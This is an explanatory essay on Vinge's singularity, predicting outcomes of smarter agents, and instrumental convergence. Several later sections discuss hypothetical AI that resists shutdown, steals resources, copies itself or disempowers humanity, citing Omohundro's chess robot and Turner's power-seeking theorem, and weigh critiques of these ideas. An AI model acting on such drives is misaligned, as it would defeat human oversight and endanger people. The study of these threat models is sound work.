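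Vinge still supported the strong version of his claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more "level-headed" picture increasingly plausible. In this picture, a superhuman mind might be a vast society of simpler agents, with one at the top that makes decisions based on what the others send it. That top agent, the only self-aware part, might be no deeper than a person. The whole mind would be a lot like a human being with extraordinarily good intuition.

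People could understand such a creature as they understand a chief executive who acts on the advice of a large staff. They could follow the decision and perhaps the reasons given for it, but they could not see the work behind the advice, and the executive probably could not either. The creature would be broadly familiar, but nobody could predict what its intuition would produce.

Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him about unknowability, and moved the dispute to timing. He took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up as processors do. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, while the speed of human brains stayed the same, and that it had not accelerated much over the following century, when computers became vastly faster. Nine days later Hanson gave up on the discussion, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed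 to mean little more than that big changes would come with superhumans. The complaint is fair, because Vinge had made his position much easier to defend by claiming much less.

Michael Lorrey, another participant on the list, suggested that the horizon moves with the observer. People who improve their own minds as technology advances would always see some way ahead and never reach the point where everything became incomprehensible. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see a horizon rather than a singularity, but he doubted that they would still be the same person. An embryo that grows into a child has, in a sense, simply got better at things, but the change is so large that this seems the wrong way to describe it.

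Vinge never abandoned the strong intuition. In a 2008 interview reproduced in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he was probably more inclined than most people to think that nobody could see past the event, and he brought up the goldfish again. Some later writers have left unpredictability out of the definition, as Bostrom wanted. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a sceptical philosophy paper, describes a singularity hypothesis as having three parts: a quantity such as intelligence, a prediction that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this will lead to a break in human history.

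The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to, because it is possible to understand a mind in general without knowing what it will discover. In Nielsen's example, the 1982 proof about quantum copying used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, but they had not noticed this consequence for half a century. People might understand how a superhuman mind works equally well and still have no idea what it will discover next year. Vinge the novelist needed to know the discoveries because his stories would have been about them. Bostrom and Hanson mostly wanted to know what kind of world to expect, and a general understanding may be enough for that.

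### The forecast in December 2026

In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by March 2023. In the text he was more cautious, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

Vinge's thirty years passed without producing a mind that was superhuman across the board, but his wider window has four years left. By December 2026, AI systems have overtaken the best people at some hard intellectual work. OpenAI (October 2026), in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that mathematicians had posed in 1991. Systems of the same generation still fail at some things people find easy. Kelly and colleagues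 (November 2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, put simple questions to 18 models, and the best five averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly every time, including on close variants of a question.

Informed people disagree about how far AI will advance in the next four years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated the question with others on Patel's programme that month, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In 1998, few people endorsed the claim that superhuman AI would appear within a few decades and transform the world within a few years of that, and Hanson called it radical. Expecting superhuman AI within a few decades is no longer radical, but the prediction that it would then quickly transform the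 world remains untested.

In his 1998 reply, Vinge also made a conditional forecast that has held up well. He worried that large software projects would keep failing because of their complexity, and that superhuman intelligence might therefore never arrive. He would bet on that outcome if programmers stuck to deterministic engineering. If they turned to non-deterministic methods more like those of biology, he thought the singularity was likely, and that in ten or fifteen years biological terms might best describe the most powerful systems. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which developers train on examples instead of writing out the rules.

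The new mathematics is also a small test of unknowability. Nobody foresaw how the local smoothing proof would go, but people had posed the problem and can read the proof, and OpenAI also published a version that a computer can check line by line. So far this is the kind of progress Hanson expected people to understand once they had it, even though they could not predict it. It is weak evidence against Vinge, however, because his claim was about strongly superhuman minds, and he probably did not mean systems that still fail easy questions.

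### What could stay the same

Bostrom's tracks end in lasting states, and later writers have asked how anything could last through so large a change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) address this question in *AGI and Lock-In*, published by the research organisation Forethought. *Lock-in* means that some feature of the world, such as the values of its dominant institution, becomes stable for an extremely long time. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) would make this technically feasible for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

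Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors interpret the founders differently. Digital minds need not die, and a computer can store exact copies of them in many places and compare the copies to repair errors. An institution run by such minds could wake an unchanged copy of an early one whenever it was unsure what its founders meant. If it were also powerful enough to hold off every rival, little could change its values.

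Vinge argued in 1993 that a mind that stayed the same size could not live forever, because within a few thousand years its thoughts would repeat like a loop of tape. It would have to grow, and he wondered what sympathy the later mind could feel for its earlier self. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could get around this problem by letting some minds grow and keeping others unchanged as a check on them. The check would work only if the preserved minds could tell whether their much more capable successors were still serving their values.

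## Confidence in the outcome without knowledge of the moves

With his track hypothesis, Bostrom tried to predict where a superintelligence would take the world without predicting how it would get there. Ten years later, Yudkowsky examined this kind of prediction in a series of blog posts. He began in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) by asking what a very weak chess player could mean by calling Kasparov better than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G".

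In any given position, the weak player predicts the same move for Kasparov and Mr. G, because she can only guess that each will play the best move she can find. Her belief about them is still testable because it concerns the result. If they play each other, she thinks Kasparov is more likely to win than to draw or lose.

Such a player has to judge skill above her own level by results. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a later parable by Yudkowsky, Mr. Humman considers himself one of the best players in the town of Skewers. He hears that his next opponent has not yet lost a game, but does not consider this important.

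### How this differs from ordinary prediction

People usually predict an outcome by forecasting the steps that lead to it. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be in a century by starting from their current positions and calculating forward in small steps. Sometimes a shortcut makes this unnecessary. If a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over every minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes because a hundred is even. But the same shortcut gives the answer for 37 minutes or any other number, so anyone who can use it also knows the steps.

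Yudkowsky contrasts these cases with a visitor to a strange city whose friend drives her to the airport. At each junction, she doesn't know whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but she is confident that they will reach the airport. She would be just as confident if they had set out from another part of the city, because her friend wants her to catch the flight, knows the roads and can plan a route.

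Some readers of the post found this less remarkable than Yudkowsky did. One pointed out that nobody can trace a pinball's path between the bumpers, but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that this is still ordinary prediction, because someone who knew the chance of each bounce could calculate from those chances alone that the ball would reach the bottom. But knowing the chance of each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to predict that he will win, because one also has to know that he is trying to.

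A third reader gave the example of a thermostat. If someone sets it to 20°C, anyone can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The reader saw no mystery in this, because the thermostat turns the heating on and off as needed to keep the room at 20°C.

This explains the airport journey well. With a full record of the weather and the visitors, the weak player could work out when the heating would come on. Chess is different because she isn't missing any facts. She can already see the whole board, but she can't work out what follows from it.

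### A player made from a forecast

In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky invented an imaginary chess player to separate confidence in the result from knowledge of the moves. Arbital calls its version of this player RandomBlue. Suppose an amateur estimates, for every chess position, the probability that Deep Blue would make each legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Her forecast for each move is therefore the same for both players, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily.

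RandomBlue plays worse than the amateur. She always plays the best move she can see, while RandomBlue plays it only as often as she expects Deep Blue to. Suppose in each position she assigns a total probability of 5% to moves that look terrible to her, because she knows champions sometimes give up a queen for reasons she cannot see. In a game of 40 moves, RandomBlue then has an 87% chance of playing at least one of these moves.

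One reader objected that this only shows that her forecast is bad. If Deep Blue would never make a particular terrible move, she should give it almost no probability, and then RandomBlue would almost never make it either. But RandomBlue would lose even if her probabilities were right on average.

To see why, suppose a hundred positions look alike to her, and in each one Deep Blue can either make a quiet move or give up its queen. The sacrifice wins by force in one position and loses in the other 99. She cannot tell which position is the winning one, but Deep Blue can, so it gives up its queen only in that position. Her forecast of 1% for the sacrifice in every position is *well calibrated*, which means that things she calls 1% likely happen 1% of the time. RandomBlue also gives up its queen about once in a hundred positions, but it does so at random, so each sacrifice has a 99% chance of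 losing.

If Deep Blue surprises her by giving up its queen, she should therefore conclude that she has lost, whereas if RandomBlue does the same, she has almost certainly won.

Arbital derives the general rule from the fact that Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest. Suppose an observer expects move x, but Deep Blue plays z, which she thought unlikely. Move x may be worse than she thought, but that would explain only why Deep Blue rejected x. Deep Blue also rated z above every other move, so z is probably much better than she thought. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, so if it plays z, she has no reason to revise her low opinion of the move.

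### Why a perfect reasoner could not be in this position

Strictly speaking, the amateur's beliefs are inconsistent. In chess, the sequence of moves settles the result, and the probability of a complete game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it:

P(game) = p(m₁) × p(m₂) × … × p(mₙ)

She assigns the same probabilities to Deep Blue's and RandomBlue's moves in every position. If she also plays the same way against both, each possible game has the same probability against Deep Blue as against RandomBlue. Adding up the probabilities of the games she wins would therefore give the same total for both opponents. Yet she expects to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue.

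A logically omniscient reasoner could not hold such beliefs, because it would see the contradiction at once. The amateur can, because there are far too many possible games for her to do the sum. She forecasts the moves from her own understanding of chess and the result from Deep Blue's reputation. The second forecast is much better, but she can't use it to correct the first, because knowing that Deep Blue will win isn't enough for her to work out which move wins.

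The conflict shrinks as the forecaster improves. Another reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* suggested a random player built from Kasparov's forecasts of his own moves. This player would be very strong but would probably lose to Kasparov, because it would occasionally make a mistake. If Kasparov had solved chess, however, he could assign 100% probability to a best move in every position, and the random player would be as strong as he was.

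Someone else in the discussion proposed treating the opponent's skill as private information, like a hand of cards. The comparison fails on an important point, because nothing on a chessboard is hidden. In poker, an opponent who raises the bet 30% of the time does so mostly with good cards, while a machine that raises at random 30% of the time does so with any cards. Even a logically omniscient player would worry more about the opponent's raises than the machine's, because the result depends partly on cards she cannot see. In chess, the difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue comes entirely from what the amateur cannot work out.

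### Measuring the two uncertainties

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A forecast with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on has an uncertainty of −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the amateur has no idea which it will choose, she can give each a probability of 5%, for an uncertainty of log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 moves will happen, but useless. If she learns enough to put 50% on one move and divides the rest equally among the other 19, the uncertainty falls to 3.1 bits.

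For the result, she can use the Elo rating system, in which a player who leads an opponent by d rating points has an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A rating lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. If we ignore draws, a 99% chance of winning leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the result. The uncertainty about 40 moves, with 20 equally likely choices for each, is about 173 bits, more than 2,000 times as much.

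By this measure, Deep Blue's match against Kasparov is a poor example of confidence in the outcome. According to *Chess and Informatics*, Deep Blue won by 3.5 to 2.5, which corresponds to a rating lead of only about 58 points. Six games are too few to measure anyone's strength, but if that figure was roughly right, the result of a single game was almost as uncertain as a coin toss. The programmers knew Deep Blue was trying to win, but they had little reason to be confident that it would. An ordinary person playing either Kasparov or Deep Blue could be far more certain of losing.

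The stronger player can also be confident of the outcome without knowing the moves. A reader of Yudkowsky's next post, *Aiming at the Target* (2008), pointed out that Kasparov would find an amateur's moves harder to predict than she would find his. He would know that she would eventually leave a piece undefended, but not when.

Elo ratings summarize past games, so someone can use them to forecast a result without a theory of how either player thinks. Because the forecasts are based on past results, they are reliable for players with long records in the same game. Elo can't provide a forecast for a player who has never played, or for a kind of contest that has never taken place.

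### What the inference requires

In *Aiming at the Target*, Yudkowsky argued generally that the more capable we think an agent is, the more probability we should put on outcomes that rank high in its preferences. To make this inference, we need to know the agent's goal. Someone who doesn't know which side Kasparov is playing can't say whether black or white will win, which is different from predicting a draw. When the goal is unknown, we may still be able to use instrumental convergence to predict some of the means the agent will use.

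The agent must also be competent in the relevant domain. A friend who never gets lost in their hometown may get lost in a strange city, and even superhuman Go programs have lost to strategies they evaluated incorrectly.

Finally, the agent must be able to achieve the outcome. No driver can catch a flight that leaves in ten minutes from an airport an hour away. Yudkowsky allowed for this by making the prediction comparative. Against a powerful enemy, we should expect a more intelligent agent to lose less badly, even if we still expect it to lose.

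One reader complained that Yudkowsky's account of intelligence could equally well define power, since being rich or well connected also helps people get what they want. A reply in the discussion separated the two by comparing programs that have the same resources, where the cleverer program is the one that gets more done. According to the same reply, a really clever agent can outdo a stupid one despite a huge handicap, but a stupid agent with powerful technology will dominate a clever one that has only human servants. To predict who will win, we therefore need to know the size of the handicap as well as the difference in intelligence.

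### Instrumental efficiency

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives a stricter standard of competence. An agent is *instrumentally efficient*, relative to an observer and within a domain, if the observer can never think of a strategy that would get the agent more of what it wants, on average, than the agent's own strategy does.

A modern chess program is efficient relative to an amateur. If one of its moves looks like a mistake to her, she should assume that she has missed something. Her only good explanation for a pawn move is that it gave the program the best chance of winning, not that the program likes moving pawns. The same program might not be efficient relative to a grandmaster with hours to study the position. According to Arbital, chess programs had probably not reached that level, and truly efficient agents were unknown outside very limited domains.

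Arbital calls the corresponding standard for beliefs *epistemic efficiency*. A superintelligence might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but people should not expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could follow the same reasoning and correct the error. The nearest familiar example is the price of a heavily traded share, which may be wrong even though hardly anyone can reliably predict which way it will move over the next month.

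We can sometimes rule out a plan for an efficient agent without knowing which plan it will follow. Suppose someone claims that a superintelligence trying to make as many paperclips as possible would follow plan X, but we can think of a plan Y that would make more. If the agent is efficient, it will not follow X, unless Y has a flaw we missed or X is better than it looks. We can't conclude that it will follow Y, because it may have found a plan better than both.

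An efficient agent will not necessarily succeed. Someone who plays noughts and crosses perfectly is efficient relative to everyone but still only draws against a careful opponent. Others can also be confident that an agent will succeed even if it is not efficient. The visitor might notice on a map that her friend has missed a faster route, but they will still reach the airport. Similarly, a company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that investors had seen long before then that keeping the executive was a mistake. Such a company may still be very likely to make and sell its products next year.

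A commenter on the entry makes the related criticism that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on an AI being better than people in every way, and that the safety problem does not change in kind when an AI reaches that point. The reply concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but defends it as something to expect of any system with enough cognitive power.

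### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares extended the inference from games to the world in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, they argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, counts the book's distinction between "hard calls" and "easy calls" among its best parts. Predicting which lottery numbers will come up is a hard call, but predicting that a particular ticket will not win the jackpot is an easy one. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think it is hard to predict how a superintelligence would defeat humanity but easy to predict that it would.

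The lottery shows that an outcome can be more certain than the steps that lead to it, but it is an ordinary prediction, like the pinball. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible draws, and only one of them wins the jackpot for a given ticket. We can work this out without knowing anything about an agent. Such predictions require little knowledge. As a reader of *Belief in Intelligence* explained, "You know nothing" if you are 99.9999% sure that an outcome will fall in a class that contains 99.9999% of all possible states.

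A chess program's victory over an amateur is a different kind of easy call. The amateur expects the program to win because it chooses its moves in order to win and is good at it. Counting positions would not support her prediction, because those in which the program has won are no more common than those in which she has won. If the book's conclusion is an easy call of this kind, it must meet the same conditions: the agent has a known goal, is competent in the domain and can reach the outcome.

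Lawfare objects that the thesis remains unproven because it depends on three open questions. Two correspond closely to these conditions. How hard it is to align an AI affects what its goals will be. Whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity depends on its competence and reach. The third question is what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. People might, for example, have years of help from slightly weaker systems, in which case the contest would not be between one superintelligence and today's humanity.

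Critics have also attacked the step from chess to general competence. internetofbugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, notes that the book describes superintelligence by two different standards, as smarter than humanity collectively and as better than every human at almost every mental task. A chess program that beats every individual player meets the second standard in chess, but it has not outdone all the world's engineers, soldiers and officials working together. This criticism of the definition is fair, but it weakens the conclusion less, because many copies of a system that meets the second standard could run at once and work together.

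Developers now train leading language models to complete long tasks, and the models themselves do much of the planning and choose the actions. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that language models have no goals because they only predict the next element in a sequence, and that any planning comes from conventional software that engineers build around them. This no longer describes the leading systems well, though which goals their training produces is still an open question.

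People also dispute whether "it would win because it is intelligent" explains anything. In the discussion of *The Futility of Intelligence*, one commenter defended the phrase by comparing it to saying that the Confederate general Robert E. Lee won a battle because he was intelligent. The comparison is reasonable, since Lee's record supports the claim that his skill helped cause his victories. But Lee beat larger armies in several battles and still lost the American Civil War to an opponent with far more men and industry.

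A more serious difficulty is that no superintelligence has ever competed with humanity, whereas the Elo forecast is based on thousands of games. The rules of chess also limit what a program can do. A novice can't imagine all its moves, but, as Arbital points out, she knows it won't reach out and upset the board. A more general agent acting outside a game has no such limit. This makes its victory harder to calculate, but also removes some of the reasons to expect that people could stop it.

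Instrumental efficiency can support the conclusion without a track record. Suppose a superintelligence were efficient relative to all of humanity, and people could describe a plan by which an agent in its position would defeat them whatever they did. Whatever plan the superintelligence chose would then do at least as well as that plan by its own standards. If it wanted people out of the way, they could confidently predict that it would win, even though they couldn't predict how. People could still dispute whether such a plan exists and whether the agent would have that goal. Anyone who accepts both has good reason to be confident in the outcome, but examples from chess will not persuade people who doubt either.

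### Uncertainty without probabilities

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, treats Vingean uncertainty as part of the wider problem of *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people cannot assign probabilities. Ngo starts from the kind of tree search that Deep Blue used. This search would play perfectly given unlimited time, but when time is limited it does not account for an opponent who may know something that the searcher does not.

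Good human players do make such allowances. When a strong opponent's move looks surprisingly bad, they suspect a trap. They steer towards complicated positions when they are losing, hoping for a mistake, and play solidly when they are ahead, even if this narrows their lead. Ngo suggests building this into the valuation of a position by estimating what it is worth given that the opponent has deliberately chosen to allow it.

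The right adjustment depends on what else the opponent could have done. An opponent who gives up a queen for no visible reason is probably setting a trap if they had many good moves, but may just be desperate if they were already losing. Every estimate therefore depends on estimates for other parts of the game, and Ngo does not yet know how to calculate them all. He proposes starting from positions whose value hardly changes when the player learns that the opponent chose them, such as one where the player can give checkmate on the next move because the opponent has probably blundered. In less clear positions, the player might replace a single estimate of 55% with a range from 45% to 65%.

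Readers of *Expected Creative Surprises* argued over such ranges in 2008. One pointed out that someone betting against a better-informed opponent can avoid losing money only by refusing some bets, which amounts to using a range. Someone replied that this also means turning down combinations of bets that are certain to make a profit. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on who is offering the bets, though refusing is usually wise against a much more capable opponent.

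A range of probabilities helps an amateur judge positions in a game against a chess program, but she doesn't need one to predict the result, because the ratings already put the program's expected score at 0.99 or more. Nobody has ratings for a contest between humanity and a superintelligence, so an honest range for its result might have to be very wide. Such a range would count against calling the result easy to predict, but it would not be reassuring, because it would include probabilities of defeat close to 1.

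## Predicting which means a smarter agent will seek

People who expect Deep Blue to win rely on knowing that it is trying to win. When nobody knows what a capable agent wants, some of the means it will use may still be predictable, because agents with very different goals need many of the same things. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such agents to drivers who have many different destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel at some point.

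Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* begins with explorers on a distant planet who find a huge alien machine of metal pipes, crossed by superconducting cables carrying high-voltage current. They can't tell whether it makes cars, computers or something else, but they would conclude that somebody built it. Pipes are a good way to move materials between fixed places, hard metal keeps them in shape, and superconductors carry electricity efficiently. Builders with all sorts of purposes would want to move materials and energy efficiently, so the explorers can tell that the machine was designed even though they don't know its purpose. We may therefore be surer of an agent's strategies than of its goals, as Arbital notes in its entry on Vingean uncertainty.

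The explorers reason from the machine back to its builders, which is easier than predicting what builders will do. Suppose one civilisation in ten makes superconducting cables and natural processes almost never do. Anyone who finds such a cable can then be nearly certain that a civilisation made it. But a prediction that a newly discovered civilisation will make them would be wrong nine times out of ten. To predict a means in advance, we need to know that most goals call for it, not just that some do.

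### Which means are convergent

Arbital divides an agent's possible plans into those that involve some means X and those that don't. X is convergent if the best plan involves X for most goals. To make "most" less vague, Arbital considers goals written as computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, discards those that are too hard to compute or pursue, and requires that the best plan involve X for at least 90% of the rest. Nobody can carry out this count, so people have to judge its likely result.

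The easiest means to predict are very broad ones. Diamonds and paperclips may have nothing in common as finished products, since a diamond need not contain any iron, but making either takes energy. Because of Vinge's principle, we can't say how a superintelligence would get its energy. But if it had to choose at the outset between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more, we could guess with some confidence that it would choose to gather more. A narrower prediction, such as that it would mine with pickaxes, is much riskier because there are so many alternatives.

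Predictions about an efficient agent also have to account for the best plan people can think of. Arbital supposes that a paperclip maximiser could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips, if nobody opposed it, by spreading as far as possible and using all the matter it reached. Someone who predicts that it would instead trade with people and respect their property has to explain how this could produce at least as many paperclips, not just more than doing nothing.

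An agent can seek a convergent means without wanting it for its own sake. Airline passengers buy tickets because they want to get somewhere. A chess program usually protects its pawns, but it will give one up if this leads to checkmate. Predictions about means are therefore unreliable when the usual means would not serve the goal.

### The chess robot and Bostrom's list

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Systems that seek goals would study their own workings and improve themselves. In doing so, they would clarify their goals and express them as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. They would then protect this function from changes, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources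 and use them efficiently.

His main example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), was a robot that only wants to play chess. If someone switches it off, it plays no more chess, so it will try to stop them. It will also try to steal resources and to break into other machines to copy itself. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he wrote that the argument about switching off was simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends, although some adults in his audiences had been furious about it.

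*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a university blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, takes Omohundro to be describing the kinds of AI system that already existed. On that reading, he was wrong. Deep Blue would never have resisted being switched off, because it searched only chess positions, none of which includes a power switch. The argument needs an agent that can represent itself and its place in the world. Arbital's entry agrees that an agent won't think of acquiring more computing power unless it understands that it is a program and does better on more hardware. The entry adds that training could produce similar behaviour without this understanding, by reinforcing whatever the system was doing when extra computing power improved its results. It judged that no machine learning system of 2016 was advanced enough for the argument to apply.

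Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in 2012. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved in a wide range of situations. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists the five that Bostrom identified: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom also claimed that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. On this view, even an agent that only wanted to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. People might be a threat to it, and their bodies contain matter it could use.

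Bostrom qualified several items on the list. An agent has this reason to survive only if its goal extends some way into the future, and software that can copy itself need not care whether any particular copy survives. He also stressed that an agent may pursue these means in ways that nobody else has thought of.

The definition depends on what it means to make a goal more likely. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument therefore needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means raising its probability, we still have to choose an alternative to compare with. Arbital gives the example of a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco. Buying it makes the traveller much more likely to get there than staying at home does, but she would be foolish to buy it if another seller charges $400 for the same journey.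 To predict what an agent will do, we have to compare each means with the best alternative, not with doing nothing.

### A theorem about forks

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the idea. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number, and an *optimal* policy collects as much reward as possible. The paper examines how many reward functions make each action optimal, rather than what an agent with a particular goal would do.

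Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it reaches a second fork, where it can choose to stay forever in a library or a garden. The robot is so patient that it cares only about where it ends up. The three endings are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order, so there are six possible goals.

| Shutdown | Library | Garden | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
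| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Going right is best for four of the six goals. The same is true for any three different numbers, so if we draw each ending's value independently from the same continuous distribution, the probability that the robot should go right is 2/3. With n endings on the right, the probability would be n/(n + 1), or 99% for 99 endings. Even if the robot doesn't value its own survival, it avoids shutdown because shutdown is only one ending, and the ending it values most is usually another one.

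Turner and colleagues define "most" in the same way. They group each reward function with all those made by reassigning its numbers among the states, as the table does with 1, 2 and 3. A tendency holds for most reward functions if, in every such group, at least as many functions lead to it as lead to the opposite.

Their main theorem is about agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Let D and D′ be two sets of situations, each a single state or a cycle of states, in which such an agent could remain forever. Suppose that swapping some states in pairs turns every member of D′ into a member of D, and that D and D′ share no states with any other situation that could be best. Then, for most reward functions, ending up in D is optimal at least as often as ending up in D′. If D also contains an extra situation that is the single best one for some reward function, the opposite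 tendency does not hold. In the example, D′ contains only shutdown and D contains the library and the garden.

It follows that optimal agents tend not to end up in any particular final state, including shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a moment in the video game *Pac-Man* when going left would lead the player straight into a ghost. Going left allows only one ending, while other directions lead to thousands. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

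They define a state's power as roughly the average, over many reward functions, of the best result an agent can get from there. If each reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. The second fork has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such rewards averages 2/3. The robot therefore gains power by going right, which is also what most goals require.

An action that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal with a probability of 1/3, and the second with a probability of 2/3. For most goals, seeking more power would be a detour, like visiting an airport with flights to everywhere before travelling to the next village.

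### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to optimal policies, for agents that can observe the whole state of their world. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expect their main conclusions to hold more generally, but have not proved it.

The argument is also strongest for agents whose goals extend far into the future. If the robot cared only about its next step, it would compare the value of shutdown with the value of standing at the second fork. Each value is a single draw, so the robot would go left half the time.

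A greater difficulty is that the theorem gives every reassignment of rewards equal weight. Suppose the robot cares only about whether it is running, so the library and the garden always have the same value. If that value and the value of shutdown are drawn independently from one distribution, going right is best only half the time. The theorem still applies to this robot, but it compares the robot's goal with goals that value the library and the garden differently, and the robot might never have had such a goal. Turner and colleagues note that some reward functions may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify good ones. They also warn that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

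They also say that they don't yet understand formally when an agent that seeks power will take it from others. The robot in the example can enter the library without locking anyone else out. To conclude that capable agents would disempower people, one must also assume that the agents' goals require things people control, and that taking those things serves the goals better than sharing or trading.

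### Gallow's random desires

Gallow accuses defenders of the thesis of confusing the claim that an agent would benefit from a resource with the claim that the agent will pursue it. The second doesn't follow from the first. Most people could use a billion dollars, yet few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. One could answer that a superintelligence could acquire wealth and technology with few drawbacks. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so nobody can say there are few without assuming something about the agent's desires.

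To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligence named Sia whose desires are random. Each possible way the world could turn out gets a value. The values are independent of one another, and each has the same average and is equally likely to fall above or below it. If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, it is then equally likely to prefer either one. In the fork, going right was best two-thirds of the time because the robot chooses again after going right. If a coin decided between the library and the garden instead, going right would be worth the average of the two, so it would be better in two rows of the table, worse in two and tied in two.

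Options are therefore an advantage only if the agent will get to choose among them. Gallow agrees that there is a bias towards keeping options open when the agent will get to choose. In one of Gallow's games, Sia can take a prize each day or wait for the next one, and the game ends when it takes a prize. If there are ten prizes, Sia should take the first only if it likes that prize best, which happens one time in ten. The bias towards waiting exists whether Sia commits to a whole plan at the start or decides each day.

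However, Gallow argues that a bias towards further choices is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Many more plans start with roulette than with the safe option, so random desires make Sia more likely to play.

This proves that the two biases are different, but the example depends on safety ending the game. Outside such games, an agent that survives can usually make more choices, so an agent with a long-term goal will often need to survive to keep its options open. Gallow has a better reply about human extinction. Other thinking agents create many of the decisions an agent faces, so a world without people might offer Sia fewer choices.

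Gallow also finds a bias towards acts with more predictable results. If the values follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected value is proportional to √(Σp²), where the p's are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. This quantity is 1 for an act with one certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two. Averaging over outcomes makes very high and very low expected values rarer, so the certain act is more often the best of several. This bias counts against some items on Bostrom's list, since an agent may not be able to foresee what it will do after improving its own mind. Gallow told commenters on a draft that an agent is more likely to choose a plan to gain power because there are many such plans, but less likely to because they are unpredictable, and that it was hard to say which bias would be stronger.

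Even where a bias exists, the favoured act may be unlikely. Gallow points out that someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither. In one example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. If plans that harm people have only a slight advantage over thousands of others, it doesn't follow that Sia will probably harm people.

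Much of the disagreement with Arbital comes from which goals each side counts. When there are very many possible worlds, a list of independent random values for them has no short description, so Arbital's collection of short programs would leave out nearly all of Sia's possible desires. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is short, and it gives similar values to similar worlds, because a world with more paperclips is always better. An agent with that goal can use more of almost any resource, whereas an agent with random desires may prefer a world in which it has few. Convergence is therefore much more plausible for simple goals without an upper limit than for all conceivable goals.

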